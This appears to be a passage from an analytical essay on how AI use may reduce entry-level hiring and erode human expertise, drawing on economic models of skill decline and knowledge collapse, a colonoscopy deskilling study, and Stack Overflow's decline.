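Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers how AI would affect their firm's hiring over the next two years. Most expected no change. About 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level workers and 5.5% expected to hire more, compared with 25% and 10% for experienced workers. The researchers had predicted that AI would raise demand for experienced workers, but it did not.

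Weak business may explain some of these answers. Among firms whose revenue was falling and likely to fall further, 42% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with more mixed results. Struggling firms may turn to AI to save money, or their managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Redesigned junior jobs

Some employers are keeping junior jobs but asking more of the people who fill them. Westby and colleagues, whom Rost and Stephany cite, found that advertisements for junior software jobs declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience, problem-solving and communication. Catrinescu reports that 35% of American entry-level advertisements now require AI skills. People with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs on Indeed in May 2026,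 and a firm that hires one of them gets the work done without training anyone new.

Some employers plan to expand entry-level hiring. IBM says it will triple its entry-level hiring in the US, and by spring 2026 American employers in one survey planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, according to Catrinescu. In May, however, entry-level advertisements on Indeed were down 7.5% from a year earlier, while senior ones were up 14.7%. IBM's plan will help the supply of experts only if the new recruits get work they can learn from.

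Checking AI output is one candidate for such work. The German managers rated the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised tasks, and Danish workers reported reviewing AI output as one of their new tasks. A senior could do this alone, much as surgeons with robots stopped needing a resident's help. Or a junior could review the output first and then compare findings with the senior, who would point out what the junior had missed. The paired conversations at the American sales company raised sales for months, so such meetings seem worth trying, but those pairs discussed their own calls, not a model's work.

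### What a count of juniors leaves out

Hiring data measure how many people get the chance to learn an occupation, but not how much they learn. Suppose a law firm used to hire 100 juniors, of whom 20 eventually became good enough to be partners. If it now hires 89 and trains them as before, about 18 will become good enough. If AI gives the partners more time to teach, 20 of the 89 might still get there. If the juniors spend their days passing on a model's answers, only 10 might get there even if the firm still hires 100, and payroll records would show no change in hiring.

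The records can also exaggerate the loss. A graduate rejected by a large firm may learn the same job at a small or new firm, and the ADP sample would probably miss this. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have relatively senior staff, so these start-ups may not hire many beginners.

It is also too early for a shortage of experts caused by weak hiring since 2022 to show up in any count of experienced workers. Someone who started work at 22 just after ChatGPT appeared was about 25 when the records ended, and would need many more years to become a senior lawyer or radiologist.

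## Whether the supply of expertise can renew itself

A shortage of experts could also harm the language models that helped to cause it. Models learn from practitioners' writing, recorded work and rubrics. People who rely on models practise less, so fewer may become, or remain, skilled enough to correct a model or work out what to do in a new situation. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes half of this loop: today's seniors get good results from AI because they spent their careers learning what a good answer looks like, and AI now lets others skip that learning.

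Economists have modelled the loop in some detail, but there is much less direct evidence for it, mainly one medical study and the decline of one website.

### Why a manager might let skills decline

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who delegates a share u of the work to AI:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

S is the worker's skill, measured by what they produce without AI, so the first term is the work they still do alone. The second term is the delegated work, where α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it and βS is the part that depends on the user's skill. A good lawyer, for instance, spots a bad clause in a draft. The last part, γu, reflects how the benefit of delegating falls as delegation spreads to less suitable tasks.

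A worker's skill gradually moves towards their potential multiplied by (1 − u), where u is the share of work they delegate. Someone who delegates half of their work therefore ends up with half the skill they could have had.

Suppose the worker's potential is 1, they have reached it, and they start delegating half of their work, with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.3. If α is 0.8, output jumps from 1 to 1.225:

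0.5 × 1 + (0.8 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 1.225

Once skill has fallen to 0.5, the same calculation gives an output of 0.775, less than the worker produced before AI. With a better tool (α = 1.4), output starts at 1.525 and falls only to 1.075, so the worker still produces more than before AI despite losing just as much skill. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can observe α or β directly, but Caosun and Aral suggest that a tool probably has a high β if experienced workers use it more than juniors do.

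At a rate that Caosun and Aral use in several examples, the first half of the decline takes about 2.3 years. With the weaker tool, output falls back to 1 at about the same time.

A manager can know all this and still want the worker to delegate. Suppose the only choice is between delegating half of the work and none of it. A manager who expects to stay for three years might discount future output at 33% a year, which makes all future output worth 3.06 with the weaker tool and 3.03 without it. A worker planning a ten-year career might discount at 10%, which makes it worth 8.88 with the tool and 10 without. The manager leaves before most of the output is lost, but the worker keeps the reduced skill. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where AI leaves a worker worse off over their whole career than they would have been without it. In their model, people who decide for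 themselves and foresee the consequences never fall into the trap, though they may still choose to let their skill decline.

Juniors could fare worst where a tool mostly replaces skill, because the least skilled people then gain the most from delegating. They delegate more, practise less and fall further behind. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, anyone who starts below a third of their potential eventually loses all their skill, while anyone who starts above that level reaches their full potential. A tool that at first narrows the gap between juniors and seniors, as the customer-support tool did, could therefore widen it later.

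Caosun and Aral list customer-service scripting among the jobs where skill would erode. But during the outages at that company, agents who had used the tool for three months stayed fast without it, which is some evidence against this prediction. Their model also assumes that using AI always reduces learning, which was not true of the people who practised writing cover letters with it. They acknowledge this limitation, and add that someone who delegates routine coding may become better at designing systems.

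### Practising for the day AI fails

Several remedies follow from the model, and most of them would somewhat reduce output now. A law firm could have associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. Staff could regularly work without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. A company could tie managers' bonuses to how skilled their staff are several years later. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) likewise finds that preserving enough practice during AI-assisted work can stop AI use and skill loss from making each other hard to reverse.

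Better AI makes such practice more necessary, at least if people have to take over when it fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who learn partly from seeing AI do the job and partly from doing it themselves when AI can't. Their learning is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is how often the AI fails. This product is 0.25 when the AI fails half the time, but only 0.0099, or about 4% as much, when it fails once in a hundred times. Workers with a very reliable AI therefore get almost no practice at handling its failures unless the firm arranges some.

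### When a whole profession learns less

Caosun and Aral mention that if many experts lose their skill at once, too few will be left to teach the next generation. Their model has only one worker, so it can't show how that would happen. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members depend on one another's learning.

They separate general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. The doctor makes the effort for the patient's sake and gets almost none of the benefit of adding to that shared knowledge. If an AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession loses what the doctor would have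 added.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. In the model, its stock X changes from one period to the next like this:

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + new knowledge) + drift

X measures how accurately the community knows something that keeps changing, and drift is how much that thing changes each period. Suppose X is 1 and drift is 0.25. People then need to add one third to X each period to offset the drift and keep X at 1. If AI permanently halved what they add, X would eventually settle at 0.74, which would be a serious loss but not a collapse.

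General knowledge collapses only if people keep studying less. In the model, knowledge of a case is useless to someone without the general knowledge to interpret it, so as general knowledge shrinks, people get less from studying their own cases and study them less. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this spiral can eliminate general knowledge only if effort is very sensitive to its reward. The elasticity must be above 4, meaning that a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than a third (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). If AI is also accurate enough, general knowledge disappears however much the community started with. With an elasticity below 4, better AI still shrinks general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

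Nobody knows whether the value for real professions is above or below 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the model's pessimistic result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which the paper does not estimate. People probably cut their effort less where the law requires it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of medicine, where compulsory years of training guarantee a minimum of learning.

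The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This assumption is already too pessimistic, since Acemoglu and colleagues cite AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some knowledge without human effort, the stock of general knowledge can still shrink but never reaches zero.

Their policy proposal is more drastic than the evidence supports. In the model, very accurate AI discourages learning, so beyond a certain level of accuracy, improvements make people worse off. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that the policy would mean a temporary moratorium on AI agents while knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Patients would get worse advice on purpose, and nobody could say where to set the cap without an estimate of the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi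 consider the idea politically infeasible. By contrast, better sharing of what people learn, for example through professional networks and open repositories, always makes people better off in the model.

### The missing grandmother

Everyone in this model is alike and lives for one period, so when the reward for effort falls, they all cut back. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities contain several generations. Anthropologists think grandmothers, who fed and taught children long after having their own, help explain why humans live so long. Senior professionals play a similar part. Many teach or set standards because they care about their students or their reputation, and AI advice on individual cases doesn't remove those reasons.

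Robbins argues that even a few such people would remove the model's zero endpoint, and the equation supports this. In the example above, if everyone else stopped contributing but seniors continued to supply a tenth of the original amount, X would settle at about 0.35, meaning the community would keep about a third of its general knowledge instead of losing all of it.

Senior experts learned their skills as juniors. A retired surgeon can teach because a hospital once let her operate as a resident. If juniors stop learning, the supply of experts will last about one more generation. Robbins's proposal deals with part of this problem by creating paid positions in which people with decades of experience would check AI output and turn its failures into new standards and training data. Juniors could learn a good deal in such a department if it also employed them.

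### A firm that runs short of seniors

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with both juniors and seniors. In the model, half of the firm's tasks in 2022 are codified and juniors do them, while the other half are tacit and require a senior. The company that sells the AI learns from all its customers, so its product gradually takes over tacit tasks that many firms share. The AI can't learn what is peculiar to this firm, such as how a particular regulator behaves, unless the firm records how its seniors handle such things. Catrinescu also assumes that juniors become seniors only through unassisted practice on tasks that AI can't yet do.

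In the main scenario, the firm needs 19% fewer juniors by 2027 than in 2022. By 2035 their numbers recover to about 4% below the 2022 level, because AI lets juniors take over work that used to need a senior. But the firm then produces new seniors at only 36% of the old rate. From 2032 it has fewer seniors than it needs, and the share of work it loses to this shortage grows from 1.5% in 2035 to 9% in 2050.

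Almost all of the fall to 36% happens because juniors delegate, rather than because AI has taken the difficult tasks they could have learned from, so the firm could limit it. If the firm gave juniors a fifth of the difficult work to do without AI, it would produce new seniors at 59% of the old rate and have nearly enough of them until 2050. The juniors' weaker work would lower its annual output by about 4%.

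A manager has little reason to pay that. For a team that began with ten seniors, Catrinescu estimates that by 2035 the firm saves €367,000 a year in wages and loses work worth €26,000.

The dates deserve little weight. Catrinescu chose the speed at which firms adopt AI, which largely determines the 2027 low point, and assumed several other important values because nobody has measured them. The model also doesn't count what juniors learn while using AI. Someone held responsible for an AI-assisted mistake may learn a lot about where the AI fails, and Catrinescu leaves open whether such learning could replace unassisted practice.

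### Who will check the work

Catalini and colleagues focus on the task of checking what AI produces. They expect AI to reduce the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes people's time. Suppose a law firm's model can review 500 contracts a day and its partners can check 50 of those reviews. The firm can sell only the 50 checked reviews, or sell all 500 and leave 450 unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards selling unchecked work, since each firm keeps the revenue while others bear much of the risk.

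Meanwhile, fewer people would be able to check AI output. Juniors would no longer do the routine work that used to teach them what to look for, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". In what they call the "Codifier's Curse", seniors would sell their experience as training data for the systems that replace them. Firms could use one AI to check another, but two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same mistakes.

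This is a theoretical argument, and its weakest assumption is that checking will stay hard. Catalini and colleagues note that AI spread first in work that people could check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. If developers find easier ways to check longer work, the shortage of checkers will matter less. For the supply contract, though, checking whether "don't sign" was good advice takes much the same judgement as giving it.

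### Colonoscopies without AI

There is little direct evidence that experienced people lose skill by working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found such evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before that, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, or 22.4%. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

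Comparing two periods can't show that AI caused the difference. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. That makes it less likely that doctors saved the harder cases for AI, but Catrinescu notes that the paper does not fully describe how patients were placed in the group without it. Detection also fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, but it would be expected if some of those centres had simply had an unusually good three months.

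The detection rate also seems to have fallen too quickly for a loss of skill. At the illustrative rate in Caosun and Aral's examples, someone who stopped practising altogether would lose only about 7% of their skill in three months, whereas the detection rate fell by about a fifth. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a drop this fast looks more like doctors watching the screen less carefully than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", in a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

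Why doctors missed an adenoma makes no difference to the patient, but it matters a great deal for the supply of expertise, because doctors could correct a lapse of attention within weeks of learning what they had missed. Three months was too short to see whether they did.

### Where programmers stopped asking

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Those answers supplied much of the programming knowledge in early language models. Programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, but 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to figures Catrinescu collected.

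The number of questions had already fallen to tens of thousands a month by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as search engines and software documentation improved, so language models did not cause all of the decline. Kallel and El Louadi describe research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that isolates ChatGPT's effect more carefully. Within six months of its release, questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar websites and to places where people had limited access to ChatGPT.

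Programmers still run into problems, so their discussions may have moved to less visible places such as private chats and companies' internal pages. AI developers may even see more questions than before. But questions on Stack Overflow led experienced programmers to write answers that anyone could read, whereas in a private chat the model answers, and a human expert contributes only if the user corrects it. The customer-support tool similarly risked reducing what its best agents contributed.

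The figures therefore show that public sharing has collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence on whether programmers know less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

### Learning from results instead of experts

The best counterargument is that training language models may soon require far fewer experts, because the models can learn from outcomes instead. If models trained this way become better than the people they replace, losing human skill might do very little harm.

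Caosun and Aral's equation allows for this. A worker who delegates everything eventually has no skill left, and output is then α − γ. With the better tool in the example, that is 1.1, more than the worker ever produced alone. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly concludes that once AI is so good that people put in no effort, further improvements only raise output. The danger comes before that point, when AI is good enough to make people practise less but the result still depends on their skill.

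But the equation treats α as fixed, and the loop matters only if α depends on practitioners. Suppose the firm has delegated everything, and the AI's knowledge then goes out of date, so that α falls from 1.4 to 1.2. Output drops to 0.9, and the worker who used to produce 1 can no longer take over. This could happen only if the AI can't keep itself up to date.

In programming, the supply of expertise can often renew itself. Software can run code and test whether it works, so a model can practise on a new library before anyone has explained it. The best-documented decline in shared expertise has therefore happened in one of the fields where models depend on it least. Catrinescu accepts that models can generate their own practice where checking is easy, but not where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

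Colonoscopy falls between these two cases. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth that a doctor removed was an adenoma, and a model can learn from that result. But the laboratory never receives an adenoma that both the doctor and the AI missed. It may be discovered only years later, as a cancer, so a developer would need long-term patient records as well as images.

Legal advice is harder still, since its results can take years to appear. A large bank can learn from thousands of repaid and unpaid loans, but a law firm may have only a handful of clients like the small manufacturer. Such work will probably still require people who can judge a model's answer before its consequences are known.

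The need also depends on how fast a field changes, which is the drift in Acemoglu and colleagues' equation. The rule for finding the slope of a line will never change, so a model that has learned it can keep it without help from mathematicians. Tax law changes often, and a new act has no past cases for a model to learn from. The model may well interpret the act better than most lawyers would, but until a court rules on it, only someone who knows tax law can judge whether the interpretation is right.

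A few thousand practising experts might be enough to write rubrics and corrections for models that everyone uses, whereas every lawyer who reviewed contracts used to need the skill. Those experts would still have to start as juniors. If no firm finds it worthwhile to train them, AI developers may eventually have to pay for the training themselves.
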